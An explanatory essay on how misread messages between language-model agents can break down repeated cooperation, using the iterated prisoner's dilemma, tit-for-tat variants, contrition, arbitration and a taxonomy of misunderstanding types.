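# Misread messages between cooperating language-model agents

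## Repeated cooperation and agents that talk

Language-model agents often work in pairs or teams and coordinate mainly by writing to each other. Sometimes one agent misreads another's message. If the two agents work for different people and deal with each other over weeks, a misreading can harm more than one task, because the reader may think the writer has broken a promise and break one in return.

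Suppose two agents share a computing budget but work for different research teams. Both teams need the same large dataset cleaned, so they have agreed that each agent will process half the batches. What remains of the budget goes to the teams' own projects. One morning agent A writes to agent B, "I'll hold off on the second batch." A means that it will wait a few hours so that B's urgent run can use the machines first. B thinks A is refusing to do its share. Nothing has gone wrong with the work yet, and A will process the batch that afternoon, but B now has to decide how to treat a partner that seems to have pulled out.

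### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study choices like B's with the prisoner's dilemma, a game that two scientists at the Rand Corporation invented around 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. In the budget case, a player cooperates by processing its share of the joint batches, and defects by spending the budget on its own team and leaving the batches to the other player. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets none.

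A player scores more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So two players who each follow their own interest get 1 point each, although they would each get 3 if both cooperated.

Repetition changes the arithmetic. Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ (delta) that the two will play again, and that B will cooperate until A defects and then defect for good. If A always cooperates, it earns 3 points a round for an expected 1/(1 − δ) rounds. If A defects now, it earns 5 points once and 1 point in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

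3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which comes to δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.8 the relationship lasts five rounds on average, and steady cooperation brings 15 points against 9 for defecting at once. A milder threat needs a longer future to work. If B would punish a defection for one round only, A could defect, sit out the punishment and return to cooperating; that gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, so δ has to be at least 2/3.

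The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that cooperation depends less on trust than on how long the relationship will last. He called the influence of future encounters on present choices the shadow of the future. The end also has to be uncertain. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

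A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that turns the history of play into a choice or a probability of cooperating. A player using *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. *Generous tit-for-tat* is the same, except that the player cooperates with a fixed probability after the partner defects. A player using *grim trigger* cooperates until the partner first defects, then always defects. A player using *win-stay, lose-shift* repeats its last move if that move scored well (3 or 5 points) and switches if it scored badly (1 or 0).

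These rules are called memory-one strategies because they depend only on what both players did in the previous round. That round has four possible outcomes, so each strategy can be described by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome, plus a fifth for the opening move. All four strategies open with cooperation. In the table, *q* is the probability that the generous player cooperates after the other player defects.

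| Chance of cooperating after: | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | *q* | 1 | *q* |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat and its generous version use only the partner's last move, and Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) call such rules reactive in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*. The other two rules also use the player's own last move. This matters when both players have just defected, because two win-stay, lose-shift players then go straight back to cooperating, while two tit-for-tat players keep defecting. As agent B sees it, B cooperated and A did not, which is the situation in the table's second column. Under three of the four rules, B defects next.

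Researchers can infer a language model's memory-one rule by asking what it would choose after each possible outcome of the previous round. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, put this question to five models from 2024 and 2025 fifty times per outcome, labelling the options L and R to avoid revealing the game. GPT-4o's answers matched grim trigger exactly. Claude Sonnet 4 defected only when its partner alone had defected in the previous round. Llama 3.3 was more generous and cooperated in 13 of 50 trials after its partner alone had defected. The prompt included the letter the partner had chosen, so the models did not have to interpret the partner's move, whereas agents at work usually do.

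### What an agent has to go on

A language-model agent knows its partner only through text. The early experiments used the simplest form of this setup. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) rewrote the payoff table as a paragraph of rules, added a line for each earlier round with both players' choices and points, and ended with a question about which option to choose. They added the model's answer to the history and sent the whole text again, for ten rounds. The model carries nothing over from one round to the next, so the next prompt has to contain anything it needs to know about the past, as a full transcript or, once the transcript grows too long, as a summary.

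Agents that talk also receive a message from their partner. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, gave four small open models a standing instruction that described the setting, the possible actions and the payoffs. In each round, an agent received a report of earlier moves and points, was asked for a one-sentence message, saw its partner's message, and was then asked to choose A or B. Neither agent saw the other's message before writing its own. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they do not directly affect the payoffs or bind the sender.

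Axelrod thought that players "do not need words, because their deeds speak for them," but messages made a large difference to the language models that Lorè and colleagues tested. Across four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, agents without messages changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time, compared with 18.9% for agents with messages. The agents with messages also cooperated more and earned more.

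Not all of that effect comes from the messages' content. When the researchers replayed single decisions with different text in the message slot, unrelated filler reduced switching in the model Falcon 3 about as much as the partner's real message did. Content did matter for Qwen 2.5, where a real message reduced expected switching by 21 percentage points more than filler presented as the partner's words.

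The models also responded differently to the same message depending on what the partner had just done. In a further test, Lorè and colleagues paired a standard message, about either mutual benefit or putting oneself first, with a partner who had or had not just cooperated. For Gemma 2, replacing the friendly message with the selfish one shifted expected switching by 12 points in one direction if the partner had just cooperated, and by 24 points in the other direction if it had not. Similarly, how B interprets "I'll hold off" might well depend on whether A delivered its batch last week.

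In a laboratory game, the record of past moves is exact. Outside the laboratory, an agent usually learns what its partner did from logs, status reports or the partner's own account, and it has to interpret those too. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) models the process as a chain in which a sender with a task in mind writes a message, and the receiver reconstructs a task from the message and acts on that reconstruction. A misreading is, roughly, a difference that matters between the sender's intended task and the one the receiver reconstructs.

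### Why agents write in ordinary language

Designers of earlier multi-agent systems used formal languages such as KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language). According to *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025), these languages specified what each type of message meant, when an agent could send it and what effect it should have. With language models, formal languages became optional, because the models can already read and write ordinary language. Agents from different companies can therefore communicate without first agreeing on a format, and a person can read the exchange afterwards.

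*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that no protocol can maximize efficiency, portability and versatility at once. It proposes Agora, in which agents handle frequent requests with fixed routines and use natural language where flexibility matters.

Another compromise is to label the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a message format with a type, such as "inform", "request" or "reject", and a free-text body. The software pastes both into the receiving agent's prompt. A label would have helped B a little. Labeling A's message "reject" would have confirmed B's reading, but "inform" would have left it open, since an agent can inform a partner of a refusal.

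Zhou and colleagues think misreadings have a deeper cause than message format. A model represents information internally as long vectors of numbers. Writing a message maps such a vector onto a short string of words, and many different vectors map onto the same words. The reader can't recover the original vector from the words, so what it reconstructs will almost always differ from what the sender had, and the differences accumulate over a long exchange. Liu (2026) estimates in *Beyond tokens* that one token (a word or a piece of one) conveys at most 15 to 17 bits, while the internal state behind it can hold more than 40,000.

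I̶t is easy to make too much of this.

The argument establishes that something gets lost, but B only needs to know whether A will process the batch, not everything in A's internal state. That is a single bit, and A could have conveyed it in English by writing "I'll hold off on the second batch until your run finishes." A longer message can also hold more than one token's worth of information, as Liu grants. Liu's plainer complaint seems more relevant. Agents write "the previous step" or "that approach" without saying which one they mean, and messages fail when the two sides differ over roles or terms. A's sentence has a fault of this kind, since B cannot tell from "hold off" for how long or for whose sake.

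Some researchers want agents to pass their internal vectors to each other directly instead of using words, which Liu calls latent communication. The two models must be compatible and open to outside inspection, and people cannot read the messages. Liu recommends this method for tightly coupled agents, such as a planner that feeds an executor, and recommends natural language where agents from different organisations meet or where people need to monitor them. Agents from different organisations will probably keep using words, and they are also the most likely to have partly separate interests and so face a prisoner's dilemma.

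### How current models play

In a social dilemma, a game that sets individual gain against the common good, recent models mostly defect when they play only once and are told to maximise their own points. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four such games and found average payoffs only 7% of the way from universal defection to full cooperation. When the same players met repeatedly, with a 0.8 chance of another round each time, the figure rose to 59%. It was between 23% and 32% when partners changed every round, even though players could look up each other's records.

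The instruction probably matters a good deal. Pal and colleagues found that adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" made three of their five models defect almost always. Cooperation also varies by model. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, mostly in repeated games, and measured cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The *CoopEval* result suggests that much of the cooperation between language models depends on a continuing relationship with one partner, which a misreading puts at risk.

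In an early study, Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that one defection, and rewording the prompt made little difference. The cause apparently wasn't a failure to spot the pattern, because when the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which earns the most against such a partner. GPT-4 started cooperating again when they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes.

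## Errors of action and errors of perception

The warning that other players sometimes make mistakes, which got GPT-4 cooperating again, covers two kinds of error. In an *action error*, a player does something other than what it intended. For example, agent A means to process its batch but starts the job on the wrong folder, so the batch is still waiting the next morning. In a *perception error*, a player does what it intended, but its partner perceives something else. If A writes "I'll hold off" and keeps to the agreement, but B concludes that A has pulled out, B has made a perception error.

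*Asymptotic behavior of strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Ioannou, 2014) gives a Cold War example of each kind of error. In 1968 an American bomber carrying nuclear weapons accidentally crashed in Greenland. In 1983 Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace, killing all 269 people aboard, and the Soviet Union later said the plane had been on a spy mission.

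Who can find out about the error matters most for cooperation. After the wrong-folder mistake, A can check its log, see what it did and work out why B has stopped cooperating. After the misreading, A finds nothing wrong in its log. A knows that it kept the agreement but doesn't know that B believes it saw a breach, so neither knows that there has been an error. Boyd and Mathew (2021), in *Arbitration supports reciprocity when there are frequent perception errors*, point out that a player who knows it has erred can accept its partner's retaliation without retaliating in turn, which ends the conflict. Perception errors leave the two players with different beliefs about what happened. An action error can be resolved this way only if the player notices it. If A never checks which folder the job ran on, it can't tell why B is retaliating, just as if B had misread a message.

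### One error between two tit-for-tat players

The distinction between errors of action and errors of perception doesn't affect how tit-for-tat is played, because a player using it only copies the partner's last move. Suppose A and B both use tit-for-tat, and A defects by mistake in round 2. B then defects in round 3, and A copies that defection in round 4.

| Round | A | B | A's points | B's points |
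|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

After the single defection, the two players take turns defecting. This alternating retaliation earns each player an average of 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A perception error starts the same cycle one round later. If A had cooperated in round 2 and B had seen a defection, B would have defected in round 3 and A in round 4.

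Only another error can break the cycle. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect until the next error, earning 1 point each per round.

To see where this leads, suppose that every move has the same small probability ε (epsilon) of coming out as its opposite. A's move in round 1 determines B's move in round 2, which determines A's move in round 3, and so on, with a chance ε of a flip at each step. If c(n) is the probability that the move after n steps is cooperation, then

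c(n + 1) = (1 − ε)c(n) + ε(1 − c(n)).

If the players start by cooperating, this gives c(n) = ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ⁿ. The last term shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the players cooperate half the time however small ε is, although a smaller ε slows the decline. With errors in 1% of moves, the cooperation rate falls to about 75% after 34 rounds and 57% after 100.

A second, independent chain starts from B's opening move. In the long run, therefore, the four possible outcomes of a round are equally likely, and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points, the same as two players would average by tossing coins. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the same result for tit-for-tat with errors.

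The calculation also works for perception errors, as long as they go both ways. If cooperation sometimes looks like defection but defection never looks like cooperation, the players can't leave mutual defection once they reach it, and both end up defecting in every round for 1 point each. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (Herrera and Kydd, 2024) notes that tit-for-tat still won when Axelrod ran a tournament with errors in both directions, because the favourable errors ended the cycles that the unfavourable ones had started.

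### How generous to be

One remedy is to let some defections pass. The generous tit-for-tat player forgives with probability *q*, and the question is how high *q* can go before a partner can profit from it. Write T for the payoff from defecting alone (5 points here), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating alone (0). The usual formula for the best level of generosity is

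q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

Each of the two terms limits *q* to prevent one way of exploiting a forgiving player. A partner that defects once and then cooperates again gains T − R at once, but in the next round it loses R − S with probability 1 − *q*, the chance that the generous player punishes it. The defection brings no net gain as long as *q* is at most 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A partner that defects in every round gets T when forgiven and P otherwise, and its average stays at or below R as long as *q* is at most 2/4 = 1/2. The stricter limit applies, so with these payoffs a player should forgive one defection in three.

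Under generous tit-for-tat, an error sets off two further defections on average before one player lets a defection pass. With errors in 1% of moves, two generous players cooperate about 97% of the time and earn 2.97 points a round each, compared with 2.25 for two strict tit-for-tat players. Generous players are easier to exploit, however. A player that always defects averages 2.33 points a round against a generous player, while strict tit-for-tat would soon hold it to 1. The philosopher Patrick Grim describes a 1992 result by Nowak and Sigmund in which generous, not strict, tit-for-tat eventually took over a simulated population whose members made random errors.

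Generosity works equally well after either kind of error, because the forgiving player doesn't need to know what went wrong. Win-stay, lose-shift also recovers from both. Either error soon leads to a round in which both players defect, and then both go back to cooperating. Recovery takes one round longer after a perception error.

A partner can exploit win-stay, lose-shift (also called Pavlov) by defecting on purpose and then restoring cooperation as the players would after an error. Defecting twice earns the partner 5 points and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation. Since the game might end after the first of those rounds, the defector's expected total is slightly higher. Boerlijst and colleagues therefore propose a variant called Prudent Pavlov, in which both players defect for two rounds before they resume cooperation. It recovers from both kinds of error and is stable with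 these payoffs if the chance of another round is above about 0.62. A partner who always defects can still exploit it every third round.

### Contrition and the record of standing

Forgiving at random means forgiving some partners who defected on purpose. A player that knew who was at fault could do better. In *contrite tit-for-tat*, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, the player records whether each side is in good or bad standing. Both start in good standing. Cooperating always puts a player in good standing. Defecting puts it in bad standing, unless it was in good standing and its partner was not, because the defection then counts as a justified punishment. A contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is in bad standing.

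Suppose again that A defects by mistake in round 2. A falls into bad standing and knows it. In round 3, B punishes A by defecting, which its good standing allows, and A cooperates, which restores A's standing. A strict tit-for-tat player would retaliate in round 4, but A counts B's defection as justified, so both cooperate. Each player earns 5 points instead of 6 over rounds 2 and 3, and neither loses any points after that.

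Contrition also did well in an evolutionary simulation by Boerlijst and colleagues, in which random new strategies kept appearing and each strategy became more or less common depending on its score. The temptation payoff was slightly higher than usual, at 5.5 points, and players occasionally made action errors. Of 100 runs that began with everyone defecting, 79 ended in contrite tit-for-tat or closely related strategies.

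Now suppose that A cooperates in round 2 and B sees a defection.

| Round | A | B | As A sees it | As B sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | both cooperated | A defected without cause |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | B defected without cause | B punished A, and A accepted it |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | A punished B, and B accepted it | A defected without cause |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | B defected without cause | B punished A, and A accepted it |

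The players are back in alternating retaliation at 2.5 points a round. Each player's own record shows that it has been in good standing throughout and that the other has repeatedly defected without provocation. A appears contrite in round 3, but it cooperates only because its record shows no dispute. B treats this cooperation as an admission of guilt, so when A defects in round 4, B counts it as a new offense by a partner that had just accepted its punishment.

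The record of standing helps only if both players keep the same one. Boerlijst and colleagues show that no fixed number of remembered moves can replace it. In a long run of alternating defections, only the player who started is in bad standing, and the first defection may be too far back for either player to remember. If language-model agents work from summaries of a long exchange, both summaries would need to record who defected first, and they would have to agree.

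### Tournaments with errors

Researchers have rerun Axelrod's tournaments with errors added, and the winner depends partly on which kind of error they add. In one such tournament, published by Bendor, Kramer and Stout in 1991, players chose how much to cooperate, not just whether to. They could not observe each other's choices directly, so a player could give generously and still look stingy. According to Ioannou, tit-for-tat came eighth of 13 strategies. The winner, Nice-and-Forgiving, cooperated fully as long as its partner's cooperation stayed above a threshold. It retaliated when the partner fell below the threshold, but returned to full cooperation before the partner did.

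Nice-and-Forgiving scored less than its partner in every pairing, but it won the tournament because strategies were ranked by their own total points and its games stayed cooperative enough for both sides to score well. Vigilant finished last even though it outscored every partner it met. It retaliated sharply whenever it inferred anything less than full cooperation, which left few points for either side to win. Ioannou cautions that Nice-and-Forgiving owed its success to the particular strategies in the tournament, since a partner with no interest in joint gains could have exploited it.

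*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift under action errors, which are random errors in carrying out a choice. According to Herrera and Kydd's summary, generous and contrite tit-for-tat both coped well, but contrite tit-for-tat did better once errors exceeded 1% and took over in the evolutionary simulations. That fits the round-by-round analysis, because both players in this tournament always knew who had defected, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to agents that misread each other.

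How well a strategy does also depends on its competitors. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reruns the original entries from their surviving code and reproduces tit-for-tat's victory. It also finds that the original field was especially favourable to tit-for-tat, and that several lesser-known entries perform strongly against more varied opponents and when there are errors.

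### People and a slightly generous partner

In 2002, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar tested generosity on people in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*. They recruited 205 participants and analysed data from 184. In each of 53 rounds, a participant had ten coins and decided how many to give to a partner, who did the same. A coin was worth half a guilder to the person who held it and a full guilder to the other, so the pair earned the most in total if both gave everything, but each person earned more in a given round by giving nothing.

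The partner was a computer program that gave six coins in the first round. After that, it returned either what the participant had given in the previous round (tit-for-tat) or one coin more, up to the limit of ten. For some participants, the computer also removed two coins from a gift in every sixth round, eight times in all. Depending on the group, it cut the participant's gifts, the partner's gifts, or each in turn. These cuts were action errors that only the giver knew about. The average number of coins participants chose to give was as follows.

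| Partner's strategy | No errors | Errors on both sides | Errors in participant's gifts | Errors in partner's gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 7.63 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 4.60 |
| Tit-for-tat plus one coin | 6.77 | 6.81 | 6.57 | 6.30 |

Errors reduced the strict partner's earnings by two to three coins a round and hardly reduced the generous partner's. Without errors the strict partner seems to have done better, but the difference was not statistically significant. By the third block of six rounds, after only two errors, participants with a strict partner were already giving significantly less than they would have without errors, while those with a generous partner were not.

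Participants also thought worse of the strict partner when there were errors. Their average rating of it on traits such as kindness and greed fell from 5.04 to between 3.76 and 4.36, while ratings of the generous partner hardly changed. Van Lange and colleagues think these impressions explain part of the fall in cooperation. But they collected the ratings only after the game, so participants may equally have judged the partner by how the game went.

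The researchers had told everyone in the groups with errors that the computer would sometimes change a choice. This warning was evidently not enough to protect cooperation with a strict partner. No group faced errors without the warning, so it is unclear how much it helped. Van Lange and colleagues expect their advice to be generous to fail among competitive partners, who would exploit the generosity. They also cite simulations in which a player does better by returning slightly less than it received when errors occur at least every other round.

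### When the players disagree about the past

Two contrite players can't recover from a conflict unless they agree on who started it, whereas two tit-for-tat players don't need to agree. The political scientists Herrera and Kydd think that governments are often in the same position as the contrite players. The two sides in the First World War disagreed over which act counted as the first defection, though the sequence of events that led to the war is not in serious dispute. The Allies held that Germany started the war by invading Belgium, and Germany held that Russia had forced it to act by mobilising.

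A and B both have the sentence "I'll hold off" in their logs, but they disagree about whether it was a breach, so a transcript wouldn't settle the disagreement.

In Herrera and Kydd's model, a player who cooperates looks to its partner like a defector with probability ζ (zeta), while a defection always looks like one. The misled player is also scored as if it had been exploited, because, they argue, people feel a perceived violation as a real injury. This scoring makes the error permanent, since nothing the player sees later can reveal it. The model is therefore harsher than the budget case, where B could discover in the afternoon that A had processed the batch after all.

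Herrera and Kydd propose a strategy called Don't Look Back in Anger. A player using it defects after being exploited or after seeing its partner defect twice in a row, with two exceptions. It returns to cooperation after two consecutive rounds of mutual defection, and it does not retaliate for being exploited if it exploited its partner in the round before. After B's perception error in round 2, B defects in round 3 and A defects in round 4. B cooperates in round 5 because it exploited A in round 3, and A cooperates because it has just gained from defecting. They return to cooperation after each has punished the other once, and neither has to accept blame or apologize.

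To test the strategy, Herrera and Kydd ran a tournament of nine strategies with both kinds of error. Each pair met 50 times for 200 rounds, and the researchers then used the scores to simulate 1,000 generations of evolution. The payoffs were 6, 5, 2 and 1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which favours strategies that return to cooperation quickly. With each error at 10%, contrite tit-for-tat averaged 2.17 points against itself, barely more than the 2.00 that permanent defectors earned against each other. Don't Look Back in Anger averaged 3.89 against itself, but it did worse than contrite tit-for-tat against a permanent defector, earning 1.67 points to 1.99.

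The researchers varied both error rates from 0 to 15%, and the strategy Don't Look Back in Anger ended with the largest share of the population in most combinations. The main exceptions were combinations where action errors were rare, in which players who retaliated only after two apparent defections in a row often did best.

The tournament is less informative about ordinary generosity. Its generous tit-for-tat player forgave only 5% of defections, whereas both terms of the formula for optimal generosity give 75% with these payoffs. A player that forgave 75% might have done much better, though it would also have given more away to the three predatory strategies in the tournament. The error rates are also assumptions. Boyd and Mathew note that nobody has measured how often people make perception errors, and that simulations have often assumed 10% and laboratory experiments between 12.5% and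 15%.

Herrera and Kydd describe relations between the United States and China after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989. Chinese leaders blamed the protests on Western subversion, and American leaders saw an unprovoked attack on a peaceful democratic movement. The United States imposed sanctions, but in 1994 it stopped tying China's trade status to human rights, and in 2000 it welcomed China into the World Trade Organization. Neither side ever accepted the other's account. The case shows that cooperation can return without agreement about the past, although both governments also had strong commercial reasons to resume it.

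In Boyd and Mathew's model, a player sometimes defects while believing that it has cooperated, and its partner sees the defection. The partner can then ask an arbitrator to judge what happened, and both players treat the verdict as a shared record of who is in bad standing. The player who loses the ruling cooperates for one round while the other defects, and then both cooperate again. This happens even if the verdict is wrong, because both players act on it whatever they privately believe. In effect, the arbitrator turns a perception error into an action error, which contrition can repair.

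The verdicts still have to be right fairly often, or players would gain by cheating or by ignoring the arbitrator. Boyd and Mathew find that if cooperating gives the partner three times what the giver loses, the arbitrator has to be right about 75% of the time when errors are rare and about 80% when they are common.

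## What counts as a misreading

An arbitrator ruling on "I'll hold off on the second batch" would need a way to decide whether B had misread it. The chain in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, which runs from the intended task through the message and the reconstructed task to the receiver's action, provides a starting point. In the paper's notation, it is

z* → m → Z_R → A_R.

The paper covers only tasks the sender wants the receiver to carry out, but the chain works equally well for promises and reports if z* stands for what the writer wants the reader to understand. In the budget case, z* is "A will process the batch after B's urgent run", Z_R is "A won't process the batch", and A_R might be a defection.

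Different wordings can express the same task, so the paper groups everything equivalent to z* into a set Z*. The receiver has misread the message (Y^I = 1) if Z_R falls outside that set. A separate variable, Y^A, equals 1 if the receiver's action scores below a pass mark.

In *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, Abbaschian (2026) uses consequences to decide how wide the set of acceptable readings should be. A misunderstanding exists when the intended and reconstructed meanings differ enough that the listener would act, commit or conclude differently from what the speaker sought. If A means to wait two hours and B thinks it will be three, B has misread the message only if the extra hour matters to B's plans. Abbaschian doesn't specify how to measure the difference, so the test still takes judgment.

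The definition doesn't depend on who was at fault. B's reading of A's careless sentence was reasonable, but it was still a misreading. It would have been a misreading even if B had corrected it a minute later.

### Why an intact message can still be misread

B received A's sentence letter for letter. *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949), which reprints Claude Shannon's 1948 theory, deals with this transmission step. If X is the signal sent and Y the signal received, the conditional entropy H(X | Y) measures how much uncertainty about X remains once Y is known. It is zero when the text arrives intact.

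Uncertainty about the meaning can remain. Suppose that agents who write "I'll hold off" mean a delay 80% of the time and a refusal 20% of the time. A reader who knows only this and the sentence still lacks

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

of information about what the writer meant, and a better channel can't supply them. Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, warns against confusing information in Shannon's sense with meaning, since a message full of meaning and a piece of pure nonsense can carry the same amount of it.

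Abbaschian traces the gap to an assumption in Shannon's theory that the rules for encoding and decoding are fixed and known. Two people have private rules that neither can inspect, and so do two agents with different training and context. At Tenerife in 1977, an airline captain radioed that his aircraft was now at takeoff, meaning it had begun its takeoff roll. The controller took this to mean it was waiting at the takeoff position. The aircraft hit another on the runway, and 583 people died.

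Uncertainty and misreading are different things, however. B could be unsure what A meant and guess right, or be certain and wrong.

### Five kinds of misreading

The agents in the budget case could misread each other in at least five ways.

| Kind | A writes | A means | B's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear referent | "The log from the last run is corrupt, so delete it." | Delete the log | Delete the run |
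| Wrongly inferred implication | "I've finished batches 1 to 4." | A is still working on the rest | A has done all it is going to do |
| Mistaken speech act | "Can you take batch 6?" | A question about B's capacity | An order to process batch 6 |
| Invented detail | "Clean the dates the usual way." | Year first, as in earlier batches | Day first |
| Dropped condition or negation | "Don't merge the files until I've checked batch 5." | Wait for A's check | Merge the files now |

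Writers easily miss unclear referents because they already know which thing they mean. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that writes "set the counter" to a second agent, and the second agent sets a different counter or the wrong value.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained that readers get more from a message than its words state because they expect a cooperative speaker to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as is needed. B reasons that if A were still working on the other batches, A would have mentioned them. This inference is sensible but fails if A routinely reports after every fourth batch and assumes B knows this.

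A wrong inference can cause harm. Reid and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a power grid and tells a public relations agent that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail but can't yet carry a full load. The second agent takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally, which causes a worse blackout. The error is partly about the word's meaning and partly about what follows from it, and in practice these kinds of misreading often overlap.

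Speech-act theory, which J. L. Austin set out in the 1950s and John Searle developed in the 1960s, separates the words a speaker says from the act the speaker performs with them, such as asking, promising or warning. The same words can perform different acts, and *Doing Things with Words* (2025) notes that listeners often have to infer the speaker's intention from the situation, convention and past experience. A message format with labels such as "request" and "inform" helps agents recognize which act a message performs, but does little for the other four kinds of misreading.

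People fill in details that a message leaves out, so the contrast seems too sharp when Reid and colleagues say they think language models, unlike people, may simply make them up. In one of Abbaschian's examples, a clinician hears from a colleague that a patient has "some abdominal discomfort" and assumes it is routine, when the colleague suspects internal bleeding. Filling a gap is a misreading only if the writer had something particular in mind. If A would have accepted any date format, B's choice falls within Z*.

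The chatbot Grok provides a real case of a dropped condition, although the instruction came from a company and not another agent. Grok had a standing instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. According to Reid and colleagues, it appeared to take this permission as an order to be politically incorrect. It also seems to have dropped the condition about evidence.

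### Where misreadings start

Abbaschian combined accounts of misunderstanding from nine fields, including linguistics, psychology and engineering, into eleven mechanisms that operate at eight points in an exchange.

| Point in the exchange | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Forming the meaning | The speaker hasn't settled what it means |
| Estimating what the other knows | The speaker or listener assumes shared knowledge that isn't there, or ignores what it knows of the other's viewpoint |
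| Putting the meaning into words | The words allow another reading, and the listener picks it |
| Sending the message | The medium removes or alters something |
| Settling what the words refer to | The two have different things in mind, or the message takes for granted something the listener doesn't accept |
| Inferring what is implied | The listener draws the wrong implication or mistakes the speech act |
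| Judging the speaker's attitude | The listener blames character or motive for an ordinary difficulty |
| Checking and correcting | Nobody exposes or repairs the difference |

Eight of these mechanisms usually create a misunderstanding. Two others, a poor medium and a harsh judgment of the speaker, usually make an existing one worse. The last, a failure to check, determines whether anyone discovers the misunderstanding.

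The taxonomy separates causes of misreading that look alike from outside. The message "I'll hold off" may have failed because its wording was ambiguous, or because A assumed that B knew about the urgent run's priority. Clearer wording would fix the first problem, but to fix the second, A would need to find out what B knows.

Abbaschian drew the mechanisms from research on people, and they don't fit language models perfectly. For example, the table doesn't clearly cover a reader that misses the "don't" in "Don't merge the files", because the instruction is explicit, has only one meaning, and arrived in full. It is also unknown whether independent coders would classify a given exchange the same way. Abbaschian alone coded the nine test cases, and six of them were invented or stylised.

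### Failures that are not misreadings

A successful lie does not count as a misreading. If A writes "I'll process the batch tonight" with no intention of doing so and B believes it, A has deceived B, but B has understood the message as A wanted.

A message can also lose part of its text on the way. If A wrote "I'll hold off on the second batch until your run finishes" and a length limit cut off the last four words, B correctly read what arrived. Abbaschian counts such cases as misunderstandings caused by the medium. It seems more useful to separate truncation from misreading, because resending the text fixes only truncation. But if a third model summarizes A's message and leaves out the condition, that model may have misread the message and passed the error on to B.

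In other cases B understands the task but does it badly, for example by cleaning the right batch with a faulty script, so Y^I = 0 and Y^A = 1. The reverse also happens. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* found that about a third of misread messages still led to an answer that passed, so checking only the results would miss those misreadings.

Finally, B may understand A's message correctly and still object to it. For example, B may know that A will process the batch in the afternoon but think their agreement required it in the morning. B then perceives a breach without having misread the message. The two may still have read the agreement differently, since "each agent will process half the batches" sets no deadline. An arbitrator may therefore have to look well before the message that started the dispute to find the misreading behind it.

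### Hard cases

The definition compares B's reading with what A meant, but sometimes A meant nothing definite. Abbaschian describes a manager who asks a colleague to "look into" an account, rejects the resulting risk analysis, and can't say what was wanted instead. Abbaschian classes this as a misunderstanding, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires an intended meaning. It may be better to let Z* contain everything A would have accepted at the time. The colleague then misread the request only if the risk analysis was outside that set. A manager who has decided less would accept more readings, so the request is harder to misread.

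A deliberately vague message can also be misread. If A writes that it will process the batch "soon" to avoid committing to a time, the vagueness is part of what A means, and B misreads the message if it takes "soon" as a promise to finish by noon. But if A chose the word so that B would expect the batch by noon and A could later deny having promised it, B's reading is the one A intended, and the case is deception rather than a misreading.

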